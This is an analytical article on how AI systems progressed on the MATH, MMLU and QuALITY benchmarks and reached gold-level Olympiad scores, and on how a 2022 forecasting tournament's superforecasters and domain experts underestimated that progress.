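Testers have moved to newer and harder problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* uses three high-school competitions, including the 2025 AIME, and rates their problems from 2 to 6 on a ten-point difficulty scale. The AIME was the source of some of MATH's hardest questions in 2021, so problems that were among the hardest in MATH now fall around the middle of that scale. Such competitions usually have the advantage of new questions every year, which a model can't have seen if it finished training before the contest.

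*MathNet* (2026) instead makes the test larger and harder, with 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. When it appeared in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3%. The nine-point gap is wide enough to rank the two models, which MATH scores no longer allow.

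## The MMLU benchmark: exam questions in 57 subjects

MMLU tests a system's knowledge more than its reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on MATH, published it with colleagues in September 2020. They gathered almost 16,000 questions from practice material for exams such as the GRE for graduate-school applicants, the Advanced Placement tests in American high schools and the licensing exam for US doctors. The 57 subjects include abstract algebra, virology, professional law and US foreign policy.

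Each question has four options and one correct answer, so guessing earns about 25%. Testers usually show the model five solved questions from the same subject and then ask it for a letter. When the benchmark came out, most models scored close to 25%. GPT-3 scored 44%, about what someone would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest.

The main MMLU score is normally the average of the 57 subject scores, which gives every subject equal weight. Abstract algebra has 100 test questions and professional law has more than 1,500, so one algebra question counts as much as about fifteen law questions. Some laboratories average over all the questions instead, which can shift the score slightly.

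Hendrycks and colleagues found that people they recruited online, without regard to expertise, scored 34.5%. They also estimated how well a test-taker at the 95th percentile does on each exam, guessing where they had no data. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives the resulting "expert-level" score as 89.8%. A single person is unlikely to score that high across all 57 subjects, because the estimate assumes a different expert for each.

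### What forecasters could know in 2022

According to Metaculus, the MMLU record on 30 June 2022 was 67.5%, set by Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind had announced in March. DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters and scored 60%. DeepMind raised the record by more than seven points with about the same amount of computing by training a smaller model on several times more text.

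Participants also had public evidence that forecasts of MMLU progress could be too low. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters had expected a record of 57% by that date, and the actual record of 67.5% was well outside the range they thought likely.

Better scores were already achievable. In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt published *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, based on a one-hour session with his research group. Google's Minerva was strong on mathematical subjects and Chinchilla was strong elsewhere, and he estimated that a system combining their strengths would score 74.2%. Nobody had built one, and he gave a 65% chance that somebody would within a year. He gave only a 20% chance that a model that searches a store of documents while it answers would set a record.

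On 20 October 2022, eleven days before the tournament's forecasts became final, Google reported a score of 75.2% with Flan-PaLM, a version of its PaLM model trained further on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. Steinhardt notes in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that October was the median month for final-stage forecasts, so many participants had probably submitted theirs before they could have read about Flan-PaLM. Participants therefore started from a score between 67.5% and 75.2%, depending on when they last checked.

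A much better model already existed by then. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, halfway through the tournament, and kept it private until March 2023. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question and some others because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another reader replied that inside information improves forecasts and that people should use it. A third objected that anyone who learns a secret under a confidentiality agreement has a duty to whoever shared it to keep it secret.

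One abstention can hardly have changed the median of a group of about 30. But published records can lag far behind the best systems, as they did for the last three months of the tournament, when a company had a system internally that scored well above the published record.

### From 75% to 92% in two years

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 44% | Answers directly after five examples |
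| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | Answers directly after five examples |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | Writes out reasoning, vote over several attempts |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Answers directly after five examples |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | Writes out reasoning, vote over 32 attempts |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 92.3% | Long reasoning |

GPT-4 raised the record by 11 points, to 86.4%, less than five months after Flan-PaLM. OpenAI got this score without having the model write out its reasoning or letting it look anything up. Steinhardt had listed several ways the record might rise, and when he reviewed them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he concluded that nearly all of the gain came from scaling up. He had expected scale to matter most but thought he had slightly underestimated how much.

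GPT-4's score of 86.4% probably understated what it could do. Steinhardt knew of several prompting methods that looked likely to raise the score, but nobody had formally documented them for MMLU, so they didn't affect the record. The Metaculus rules, which copy Hypermind's, count only results from published papers or official lab announcements, and they exclude models trained specifically on MMLU data.

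Google's claim to the record in December 2023 depended on the testing method. Google had Gemini Ultra answer each question 32 times with written reasoning and counted the majority answer if enough attempts agreed. When tested as OpenAI had tested GPT-4, with five examples and a direct answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Microsoft researchers responded within days by using elaborate prompts to get 90.1% from GPT-4. Some of the rise from 86.4% to 90% therefore came from better ways of questioning models about as capable as GPT-4.

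OpenAI had regained the MMLU lead by the end of 2024. A Metaculus forecasting question about which lab would lead, *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024), covered only publicly available models and resolved in OpenAI's favour. Reasoning models mattered less on MMLU than on MATH, because o1 raised the MMLU record by only about two points.

The dispute over allowing calculators and computer code made the MATH record uncertain in 2023, but it hardly arises on MMLU. In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, someone who had helped collect MATH's human scores argued strongly against allowing tools on MATH but did not object to a calculator on MMLU, because many of the original exams permit one.

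### Where the forecasts went wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts gave the MMLU outcome a 25% probability and superforecasters gave it 7.2%. The superforecasters' figure was their lowest for any of the three written benchmarks. The experts' figure was slightly higher than the one they gave for MATH.

FRI's summary doesn't include medians for MMLU, but Steinhardt's August 2023 comparison narrows down what they were. At the time, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 90.2% for the 2024 record, and both of the tournament's groups had lower medians. The Metaculus forecasters gave about a 50% chance that the record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been close to 90%. They gave about a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, which must therefore have been higher. The experts' range from median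 to 95th percentile was also narrower than the superforecasters'.

These facts imply that the experts' median was higher than the superforecasters'. For example, suppose the superforecasters' median was about 80%, ten points below their 95th percentile. The experts' median was less than ten points below a higher 95th percentile, so it must have been above 80%.

Steinhardt also says that the tournament asked for the records in 2024 and 2030, which rules out a mid-2025 deadline for MMLU. The question could have closed in June 2024, when the record was about 90%, or in December, when it was 92.3%. On either date, the result was roughly at or above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. A median forecast of 80% would have been about 10 points too low in June and 12 in December. A forecaster who knew that Flan-PaLM had already scored 75.2% could not have been too low by more than about 17 points.

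The superforecasters' main mistake was centring their forecast too low. Their range was already wider than the experts', and they had little room to extend it upwards, since their 95th percentile was only ten points below 100%. They would have had to raise the whole forecast by several points to make the actual result unremarkable. The experts' central forecast was closer, but Steinhardt thought the experts were probably overconfident about extreme outcomes. A 30% chance of a result that they considered a one-in-twenty event supports his view. He blamed a lack of practice, since most novice forecasters make their ranges too narrow.

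FRI's 25% seems high given this evidence, and the MATH forecasts suggest why. Steinhardt reports that the experts' 2024 forecast for MATH had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. A single probability curve through those values would give little more than a 5% chance of a result as high as the end-of-2024 record of 94.8%, but FRI reports 21.4%. Either FRI averaged the individual experts' probabilities, as its MATH figures had already suggested, or the questions closed in June 2024, when the MATH record was 91.1% and a single curve could have given about 21%.

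The MMLU figures fit either explanation. If the superforecasters' 95th percentile and the June 2024 record were both about 90%, a single curve gives a probability near 5%, not far from FRI's 7.2%. With the December record of 92.3%, a single curve would give less than 5%, and only averaging would explain FRI's 7.2%.

Superforecasters did worse on MMLU than on MATH, even though the MATH record rose much further. Minerva may be the reason. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was only 55%, but they raised their forecasts a lot after Minerva scored 50.3%. MMLU scores made no comparable jump while they could still revise. Flan-PaLM was an improvement of under eight points and came at the very end of that period, and GPT-4 made the big jump more than four months after forecasts closed.

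The superforecasters' 95th percentile was also close to 89.8%, the accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. Some participants may have seen that figure as a natural limit for AI systems, though this is a guess.

### How soon the record passed the 2024 forecasts

GPT-4, which OpenAI announced on 14 March 2023, almost certainly beat the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024. It scored 86.4%, and for their median to be higher, the upper half of their forecast, up to the 95th percentile, would have had to fit into about four points. That would be remarkably confident for a forecast two years ahead, especially from the group with the wider range. The forecast was thus passed less than five months after it was made, and before FRI published the tournament's first results in July 2023.

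GPT-4 may also have exceeded the experts' median forecast. If that forecast was above GPT-4's score of 86.4%, another model had exceeded it by December 2023, when Gemini Ultra and Microsoft's version of GPT-4 reached 90%. Either way, this happened at least six months before the forecast's deadline, or at least a year before if the deadline was in December 2024.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of MMLU's questions are faulty, which limits how high a meaningful score can be. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49% of all the questions contain an error. Some have the wrong option marked as correct, some have two correct options or none, and some are too unclear to answer, often because the passage or diagram they refer to is missing. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions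 checked.

A system that knew every subject perfectly would lose points on many of these questions. It would score about 93.5% if it never matched the answer key on a faulty question, about 95% if it matched the key a quarter of the time, as guessing would, and just under 97% if it matched half the time. So o1's 92.3% was probably within five points of the best score that knowledge alone could earn. A system could score higher than that by memorising the wrong answers from its training data, but that shouldn't count as progress.

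The ceiling also makes errors in percentage points misleading to compare across benchmarks. Even a flawless system would score only about 95% on MMLU, so a forecaster whose median was 85% could be at most about ten points too low. MATH left far more room, because its record was only 50% in 2022. A 10-point error therefore covers a larger share of the remaining room on MMLU than on MATH, which is how superforecasters could miss by fewer points on MMLU and still have given the outcome a lower probability.

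Gema and colleagues published their estimate in June 2024, so no participant could have used it in 2022. Knowing about the errors would have given participants a reason to lower their 95th percentiles, which were already too low. The errors matter more for the tournament's MMLU question about 2030. The record has been above 92% since 2024, so that question can now measure little except how often systems agree with a faulty answer key.

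## The QuALITY benchmark: questions about long texts, and the nearest miss

QuALITY tests how well a system understands a long text. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts gave the actual result a probability of 43.5% and superforecasters gave it 20.1%. Each group gave the outcomes of the other AI questions lower probabilities. A result exactly at a group's median forecast would get 50%, so the experts seem to have been almost right. Their forecast may have been close partly because hardly anyone was submitting new models to the benchmark's leaderboard by 2024.

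### How the test works

The benchmark comes from *QuALITY* by Pang, Parrish and colleagues at New York University (2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, mostly science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s, along with magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts are about 1,500 to 6,000 words long, but most of the best language models of 2021 could take in only a few hundred words at a time.

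The team hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. They read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, with four options each. Pang, Parrish and colleagues' conference slides, also titled *QuALITY* (2022), give an example about Dr. Lessing, who is worried about his book. The wrong options are that he dreads the time it will take to revise, doubts his qualifications, or wonders how to leave out confusing information about a boy. The right answer is that having to back up his claims could stop him from being objective. An author might worry about any of the four, so a reader has to know the story to choose correctly.

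To find the harder questions, the team gave each one to five people who had not read the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords, and five more to choose an answer, though an average text takes about 25 minutes to read. A question went into the "hard" subset if most of the five got it wrong but people who had time to read the text agreed on the right answer. Almost exactly half the questions qualified, and the question writers earned a bonus for each one.

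Hurried readers can get a question wrong even when it doesn't require understanding the whole text. The unhurried readers also judged how much of the text each question needed, and for the hard questions they chose "at least a third" or more only 26% of the time. According to *L-Eval* (2023), which introduced another test of long-text reading and reused 202 of the questions, most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting the right paragraphs. Software could already find relevant paragraphs fairly well in 2022.

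To measure human accuracy, the team had three new readers answer each of 367 questions and took the majority answer. The majority answer was right on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. A single careful reader would probably score a little lower.

### What forecasters could see in 2022

The best system that Pang and colleagues built in 2021 scored 55.4% on the full test. It picked out the sentences most relevant to each question, up to about 300 words, and answered from those. The same model scored 43.3% when given only the question and the options. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model gained more from the questions and options alone than from the text. On the hard questions, the best score was 46.7%.

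In May 2022, a month before the tournament began, a team that included researchers at Soochow University scored 62.3% on the full test and 54.7% on the hard subset. This was still the top entry when forecasts closed in October, according to the leaderboard on the *QuALITY* page of NYU's machine-learning group for language. The team used a search step and a fairly small model trained for the task. The leaderboard did not yet include a large general-purpose language model, although such models held the records on MATH and MMLU. Participants therefore had to guess how much scores would rise once somebody tried one.

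### The SAT-style score

The leaderboard ranks systems by accuracy but also lists an SAT-style score, named after the American college admissions test. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and a blank counts as zero. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets about one right for every three wrong and scores zero on average.

If a system answers every question and its accuracy is *a*, then its share of wrong answers is 1 − *a*, and its score is

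*a* − (1 − *a*)/3 = (4*a* − 1)/3.

On the SAT-style scale, 25% accuracy scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Each point of accuracy adds one and a third points of score, so the same progress looks larger on this scale. On the hard subset, the record in May 2022 was 54.7% accuracy, an SAT-style score of 39.6. Humans got 89.1% accuracy, a score of 85.4.

The formula doesn't work for systems that leave questions blank. In June 2023, a Stanford entry based on GPT-4 had an accuracy of 76.2% on the hard subset. The formula gives a score of 68.3, but the listed score is 69.3, which implies that the system left about 3% of the questions blank.

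### A record that stopped moving

| Date | System | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, hard subset | SAT-style score, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Human readers, majority vote | 93.5% | 89.1% | 85.4 |
| December 2021 | New York University's search and DeBERTaV3 | 55.4% | 46.1% | 28.1 |
| May 2022 | Soochow University's CoLISA | 62.3% | 54.7% | 39.6 |
| June 2023 | Stanford's RAPTOR with GPT-4 | 82.6% | 76.2% | 69.3 |
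| September 2024 | Powerdrill's RAPTOR with GPT-4o | 83.1% | 77.3% | 69.7 |

Most of the progress came in one step, when RAPTOR, with GPT-4 answering the questions, raised the SAT-style record by 30 points within eight months after forecasting closed. RAPTOR summarises a text at several levels of detail and then looks up the summaries and passages relevant to a question. The record rose by another 0.4 of a point over the next fifteen months. The test has 1,044 hard questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.3 points of accuracy, and the later gain could easily be noise. If RAPTOR had guessed on the questions it left blank, it would probably have come within half a point of its successor.

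Over the same fifteen months, the MATH record went from about 70% to almost 95%. The QuALITY record probably stayed at 83%, ten points below human readers, because few people were testing AI systems on it, though it's possible that the systems couldn't do better. NYU MLL lists only five ranked entries dated 2023 or 2024, none under the name of a major AI laboratory. One is a version of GPT-3.5 and another is Vicuna-7B, a small model that scored below the team's own 2021 system. OpenAI's o1, which set new records on MATH and MMLU in September 2024, is not listed.

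Pang and colleagues kept the answers to QuALITY's test questions private, so a laboratory has to submit its model's responses to get an official score, whereas anyone can mark a model on MATH because its answers are public. Keeping the answers private makes them harder for a model to memorise, but the extra work gives laboratories a reason to skip a benchmark that was getting less attention each year. A laboratory can instead use the development set, a separate batch of questions with public answers. Anthropic did so in 2022 with a 52-billion-parameter model that scored 66.9%. The page's maintainers added the result in November, too late for the tournament, and left it unranked because it was not on the test set.

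### Which score the tournament used

FRI's summary of the scoring gives no median, range or resolved value for QuALITY, and it does not specify whether the question concerned plain accuracy or the SAT-style score. Circumstantial evidence points to the SAT-style score on the hard subset. Metaculus already had questions about what that score would be by the start of 2025, 2030 and 2040, and Pang and colleagues advertised them in their 2022 slides. Anyone looking for a ready-made question about QuALITY that summer would have found them. The first also has the end-of-2024 deadline that the tournament probably used.

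If the tournament used that measure and relied on the leaderboard, its result would have been 69.7. The uncertainty about deadlines that complicates MATH would hardly matter here, because the record was 69.3 in June 2024 and 69.7 at the end of that year. The leaderboard shows no update after September 2024.

### Did the experts come close?

Suppose the result was 69.7, and that FRI's percentages are the chance each group gave to a score at least that high, read off a single curve for the group. The experts' 43.5% then puts the result at their 56.5th percentile. Assuming straight lines between the percentiles, that is about a quarter of the way from their median to their 75th percentile. The 75th percentile can't be above 100, so their median must have been at least 59. The typical expert's forecast was then at most 11 points too low, on a measure that had just risen by 30.

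The same method gives only a wide range for the superforecasters' median, from the old record of 39.6 to 69.7, because their 20.1% puts the result at about their 80th percentile. A narrower estimate needs an assumption about how spread out their forecast was. In the Metaculus forecast for the start of 2025, half of the probability lay in a range about 18 points wide. If each group in the tournament had a bell-shaped forecast with the same spread, the medians would be as follows.

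| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result or higher, from FRI | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Estimated median | 67 or 68 | 59 |
| Estimated error of the median | 2 points too low | 11 points too low |
| Estimated probability of matching human readers (85.4) | 9% | 2% |

The first row comes from FRI, and the other rows would change with a different spread. The experts' good result doesn't depend on the SAT-style score. If the question was about accuracy on the hard subset, where the record was 77.3%, the straight-line method puts the experts' median at most 8 points too low. If it was about accuracy on all the questions, their median was at most 6 points too low.

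This comparison depends on the single curve. Judging by the MATH figures, FRI may have averaged the individual forecasters' probabilities, and an average of 43.5% could come from sharply divided forecasts. If nine AI specialists answered, the number Hadshar gives for one of the other questions, four might have given the result a 90% chance and the other five about 6%. The average would still be 43.5%, but the median expert would have been badly wrong. A split that extreme is unlikely, but a milder one would also make the typical expert look more accurate than they were.

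The wording FRI used gives some support to this possibility. FRI wrote that language models did significantly better than anticipated on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which is an odd way to describe a QuALITY result just above the experts' median. But the sentence covers three benchmarks and both groups, so it may be imprecise about QuALITY.

A less likely reading is that FRI's percentages measure the chance of a score within some band around the result. With the spread assumed above, the band would need to be at least 15 points wide to hold 43.5% of the experts' probability. If it was exactly that wide, the experts' median was exactly right and the superforecasters' median was about 17 points off. So the experts did well on this reading too, and averaging is the main reason to doubt that they were close.

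On the single-curve reading, the superforecasters' 20.1% was an ordinary miss, much milder than their 7.2% on MMLU.

### Metaculus expected too much

Metaculus users forecast the SAT-style score over much the same period and made the opposite mistake, forecasting too high. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* covered the record by 1 January 2025, when the leaderboard's top entry stood at 69.7. The median forecast, from 34 people, was 78.9. By the formula, that is about 84% accuracy, compared with an actual 77%.

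Half of the forecast's probability lay between 70.3 and 88.2, and the leaderboard's record was just below that range. The forecast's tail probability, meaning the chance it gave to a score at least as high as the record, would therefore be a little over 75%, far higher than either tournament group's. This is another case where overestimating improves a forecast's result on that measure.

If the tournament used the same measure and a single curve, the experts' median in October 2022 was closer to the result than Metaculus' forecast. The experts were about 2 points too low, by the estimate above, while Metaculus was 9.2 points too high. The superforecasters were also too low, by an estimated margin slightly larger than Metaculus' error. This is odd because the Metaculus forecasters could keep updating after GPT-4 came out and the tournament's participants could not. The later information may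 even have made the Metaculus forecast worse. Anyone who had seen GPT-4 and its successors do well on other tests would reasonably have expected the same on QuALITY, and would have forecast too high because nobody submitted the newer models.

The tournament's participants probably didn't foresee this neglect either. They had expected slower progress on all three benchmarks, and on QuALITY the official record happened to stop near the experts' forecast. On the spread assumed above, if one laboratory had submitted a system that matched the human score of 85.4, the probability given to the outcome would have dropped to about 9% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. Both are lower than the figures FRI reports for MATH and MMLU. A wider spread would make the drop smaller, but QuALITY would no longer be the question on which the forecasters did best.

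The same problem affects forecasts for 2030. Metaculus users have forecast a best SAT-style score of 96.9 by January 2030, which corresponds to 97.7% accuracy on the hard questions. The human readers agreed with the answer key on only 89.1% of those questions, and *L-Eval* had to correct or delete some of the questions it borrowed because of errors in the key. A system could therefore read better than any person and still fall short of the forecast, and its score would not count on the leaderboard unless somebody submitted it.

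## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: the largest miss

For the tournament's fourth AI question, forecasters predicted the year an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their answers were years rather than scores, so they could be wrong by decades. The contest usually takes place in July, so the first one after the forecasts closed was in 2023.

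Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores in July 2025, at the third Olympiad after the forecasts closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. Neither group gave a lower probability to any of the other AI results.

### What a gold medal requires

More than 100 countries each send up to six secondary-school students to the Olympiad. They get three problems on each of two days and have four and a half hours a day to solve them. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

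The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad was to find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. A contestant might guess this after trying a few values, but the harder part is proving that no other number works.

Roughly one in twelve contestants receives gold, so the score needed for it depends on how hard the problems were. It was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A system that earned 28 points by solving four problems perfectly and getting nothing on the other two would have won gold in 2021 but not in any of the next four years. Forecasters therefore had to predict the difficulty of future contests as well as the progress of AI.

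### How late the forecasts were

The tournament's most often quoted median forecasts for gold are 2035 from superforecasters and 2030 from domain experts. Gold came in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters' median and five years earlier than the experts'. Counting from October 2022, the wait was less than three years, compared with the almost 13 years superforecasters expected and the almost eight experts expected.

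FRI's summary does not list the outer percentiles, but if FRI read its probabilities off a single curve for each group, we can infer roughly where the ranges began. In that case, the superforecasters' 5th percentile must have been after 2025, so the result fell outside their 90% range. The experts' 5th percentile was 2025 or earlier and their 25th was after 2025, so the result fell near the early end of their 90% range.

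The summary also doesn't specify whether 2.3% and 8.6% are the chances of gold *by* 2025 or *in* 2025. "By 2025" is much more likely, because FRI averages these figures with the ones for the three benchmarks, which makes sense only if all four measure the same kind of thing. The experts also spread half their probability over the eight Olympiads from 2023 to 2030, an average of about 6% each, so it would be odd for them to put 8.6% on the third alone. Even if "in 2025" were right, the superforecasters' chance of gold by 2025 would be under 7%, assuming neither group thought 2023 or 2024 more likely than 2025. The experts' could be as high as 26%, which would make their miss an ordinary one.

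On the likelier reading, the late medians are only part of the error. If someone with a median of 2035 thought an AI had the same chance of winning a first gold at every Olympiad, that chance would be about 5% a year, which adds up to 15% by 2025. For a median of 2030, the total by 2025 would be 23%. Both groups gave much lower probabilities, so they must have thought a gold in the first few years was particularly unlikely. That would be reasonable if AI systems had to improve gradually through bronze and silver over several contests, but they went from silver to gold in one year.

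On MATH and QuALITY, a minority of optimists may have pulled up a group's average and made the typical forecaster look more accurate than they were. There could have been few such optimists here if FRI averaged individual probabilities. An average of 2.3% would mean that at most about one superforecaster in 22 gave gold by 2025 at least an even chance, and the limit for experts is about one in six. If turnout matched the figures Hadshar gives for a question about advanced AI, roughly 30 superforecasters and nine AI specialists, that is no more than one person in each group. If FRI used a median curve instead, there could have been more optimists.

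### One point short in 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two systems on that year's Olympiad problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and DeepMind trained it by rewarding it for proofs that passed the check. AlphaGeometry 2 specialises in geometry. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's last problem, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four complete proofs earned 28 points, one short of gold.

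The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs under the Olympiad's rules. Gowers is a Fields medallist who won Olympiad gold as a student, and Myers chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. But the systems did not work under the contestants' conditions. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

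Bettors argued about these conditions on a similar play-money market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which covered results through the end of 2025. After the silver result, one user asked whether a score would count if people had translated the problems and the output was hard for humans to read. Another replied that formal proofs counted. The market's rules also limited an AI to 4.5 hours a day. If the AI had scored one more point in 2024, FRI would have had to decide whether a system that took three days over a problem could win a contest with a 4.5-hour limit. If FRI had said yes, both groups' forecasts would have looked even worse.

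### Two scores of 35 in 2025

Shortly before the 2025 contest in Australia, no AI had reached a gold-level score, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI announced a gold-level score right after the closing ceremony and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday. Both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points each. The gold cutoff was exactly 35, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver.

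*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement in which OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described the test conditions. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, reading the official problem statements and writing its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI organised the grading itself. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on a score, according to a company statement quoted in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*. The company also published the proofs, so other mathematicians could check them.

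Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a language model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. It too read the official problems, wrote in ordinary language and kept to the time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they use for students. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed its gold-level score of 35 points. He cautioned that the organisers could not verify the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether any person had helped.

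| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (needed for gold) | 28 (29) | 35 (35) | 35 (35) |
| Time | Minutes to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Problems given as | Formal translations made by people | Official text | Official text |
| Graders | Gowers and Myers | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists |

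The change from Lean to ordinary language brought the systems closer to the students' conditions but removed the automatic check on proofs. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that some mathematicians were wary for this reason, and because the companies had disclosed so little about how the models worked. The worry applies more to OpenAI's score than to Google's, since independent graders marked Google's proofs.

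Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the gold-medal result mostly realised potential that earlier models already had. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had run publicly available models on the same problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the medium-difficulty problems when allowed four attempts and came fairly close on two others, but its total was well below the bronze threshold. Anyone following public models in the spring of 2025 could have expected gold within a year or two, but would have had good reason to doubt that it would come that July.

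### Did the results meet the question's wording?

In its chart of the forecasts, FRI describes the question as asking in what year AI will win a gold medal at the Olympiad. No AI has literally done this, because only students can win medals. FRI accepted "gold-level performance", which is the only sensible reading. Google's result meets that standard under the official time limit and official marking, so OpenAI's score is not needed to settle the question.

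The verdict would have been different under a rule requiring open access. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires a system whose code is public, and neither winning system qualified. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, OpenAI called its entry an experimental research model and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In August, Google began selling a faster version of Deep Think that reached only bronze level in the company's own tests.

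A member of the Lean community (2023) foresaw this problem in a discussion of the rules for a trading firm's $10 million in prizes for an AI that could win Olympiad gold. The member worried that a technology company might win gold with a system that didn't count because parts of it were proprietary, and that other teams would then rush to repeat the feat a year later. If the rules had required the system to be public before the contest started, the earliest possible date for a qualifying gold would have been July 2026. That would still be four years earlier than the experts' median forecast and nine years earlier than the superforecasters', but the question would not have been among the 38 that FRI scored.

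In 2019, a group including Lean's developers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules also called for formal problems, formal proofs and a system released before the contest. Neither gold-level entry used formal proofs. Harmonic, an American start-up, announced formal proofs of the same five problems a week later, though the Olympiad had not marked them. FRI counted the July results, so either the tournament's rules had no such conditions or FRI did not enforce them.

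### Why the forecasters expected a longer wait

In 2022, AI had solved few Olympiad problems. In February, OpenAI reported that a theorem prover had solved two problems adapted from the contest. In early November, days after the tournament's forecasts became final, Meta announced that one of its systems had solved ten. These problems came from many years of contests, and no system could attempt all six problems from a new one.

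After Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, a reader who commented on *AI Forecasting One Year In* that summer was surprised that Metaculus' date for Olympiad gold had hardly moved. Caution was reasonable because a program can mark a MATH answer, but an Olympiad proof may run to several pages and needs an expert to mark it. That also makes it hard to train a model by rewarding good proofs. Wei gave hard-to-verify proofs as one reason why OpenAI's result was a big deal. He also estimated that a top human needs about one minute for a MATH problem, ten for one from the AIME and 100 for an Olympiad problem. Forecasters who saw a large gap between MATH and the Olympiad were right, but they overestimated how long it would take to close.

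The tournament teams' written reasons concern AI in general, mostly the arrival of human-level systems. Several teams reported the view that deep learning had fundamental limits and that AI would need some new breakthrough. One recorded the stronger claim that current research was a dead end for human-level AI. Another, according to Hadshar, mentioned members who thought that progress would require a better understanding of human mental processes. These arguments were wrong about the Olympiad. Both gold-level systems were language models built by deep learning, without anyone first working out how human mathematicians think, and OpenAI said that its model used general-purpose techniques rather than methods designed for the contest.

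The milder doubt, that bigger models alone would not be enough, was more accurate. The laboratories needed new methods, above all the training that produced reasoning models such as o1. Larger versions of the 2022 models might not have reached gold by 2025. The mistake was to assume that new methods would take a long time to find.

Some team members took a "long view" of AI's roughly 75-year history, in which they said many optimistic predictions had ignored obstacles. In a famous example from mathematics, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and none did. But these failures are weak evidence of how fast progress will be once a method has started to work. Colleagues with shorter timelines said machine learning had reached other milestones early, and it reached the Olympiad milestone early too.

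Doubts about human-level AI can explain only part of the delay that the superforecasters expected. The tournament defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn a video game. The superforecasters' median date for such a system was 2060, about 25 years after they expected Olympiad gold. They evidently thought that an AI could win gold without being generally intelligent, but that this was still more than a decade away.

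At the 2026 Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July, several AI systems scored a perfect 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

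## Superforecasters and domain experts compared

Domain experts assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual result as superforecasters did on each of the four AI questions. Over all 38 resolved items, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

| | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY (SAT-style score) | Olympiad gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 94.8% | 92.3% | 69.7 | 2025 |
| Superforecasters' median | Under 80% | Probably under 86.4% | About 59 | 2035 |
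| Their error | At least 15 points too low | Probably 6 points or more too low | About 11 points too low | 10 years too late |
| Domain experts' median | 80% | Above the superforecasters', under 90.2% | 67 or 68 | 2030 |
| Their error | 15 points too low | At least 2 points too low | About 2 points too low | 5 years too late |
| Superforecasters' probability for the outcome | 9.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% | 2.3% |
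| Domain experts' probability for the outcome | 21.4% | 25% | 43.5% | 8.6% |
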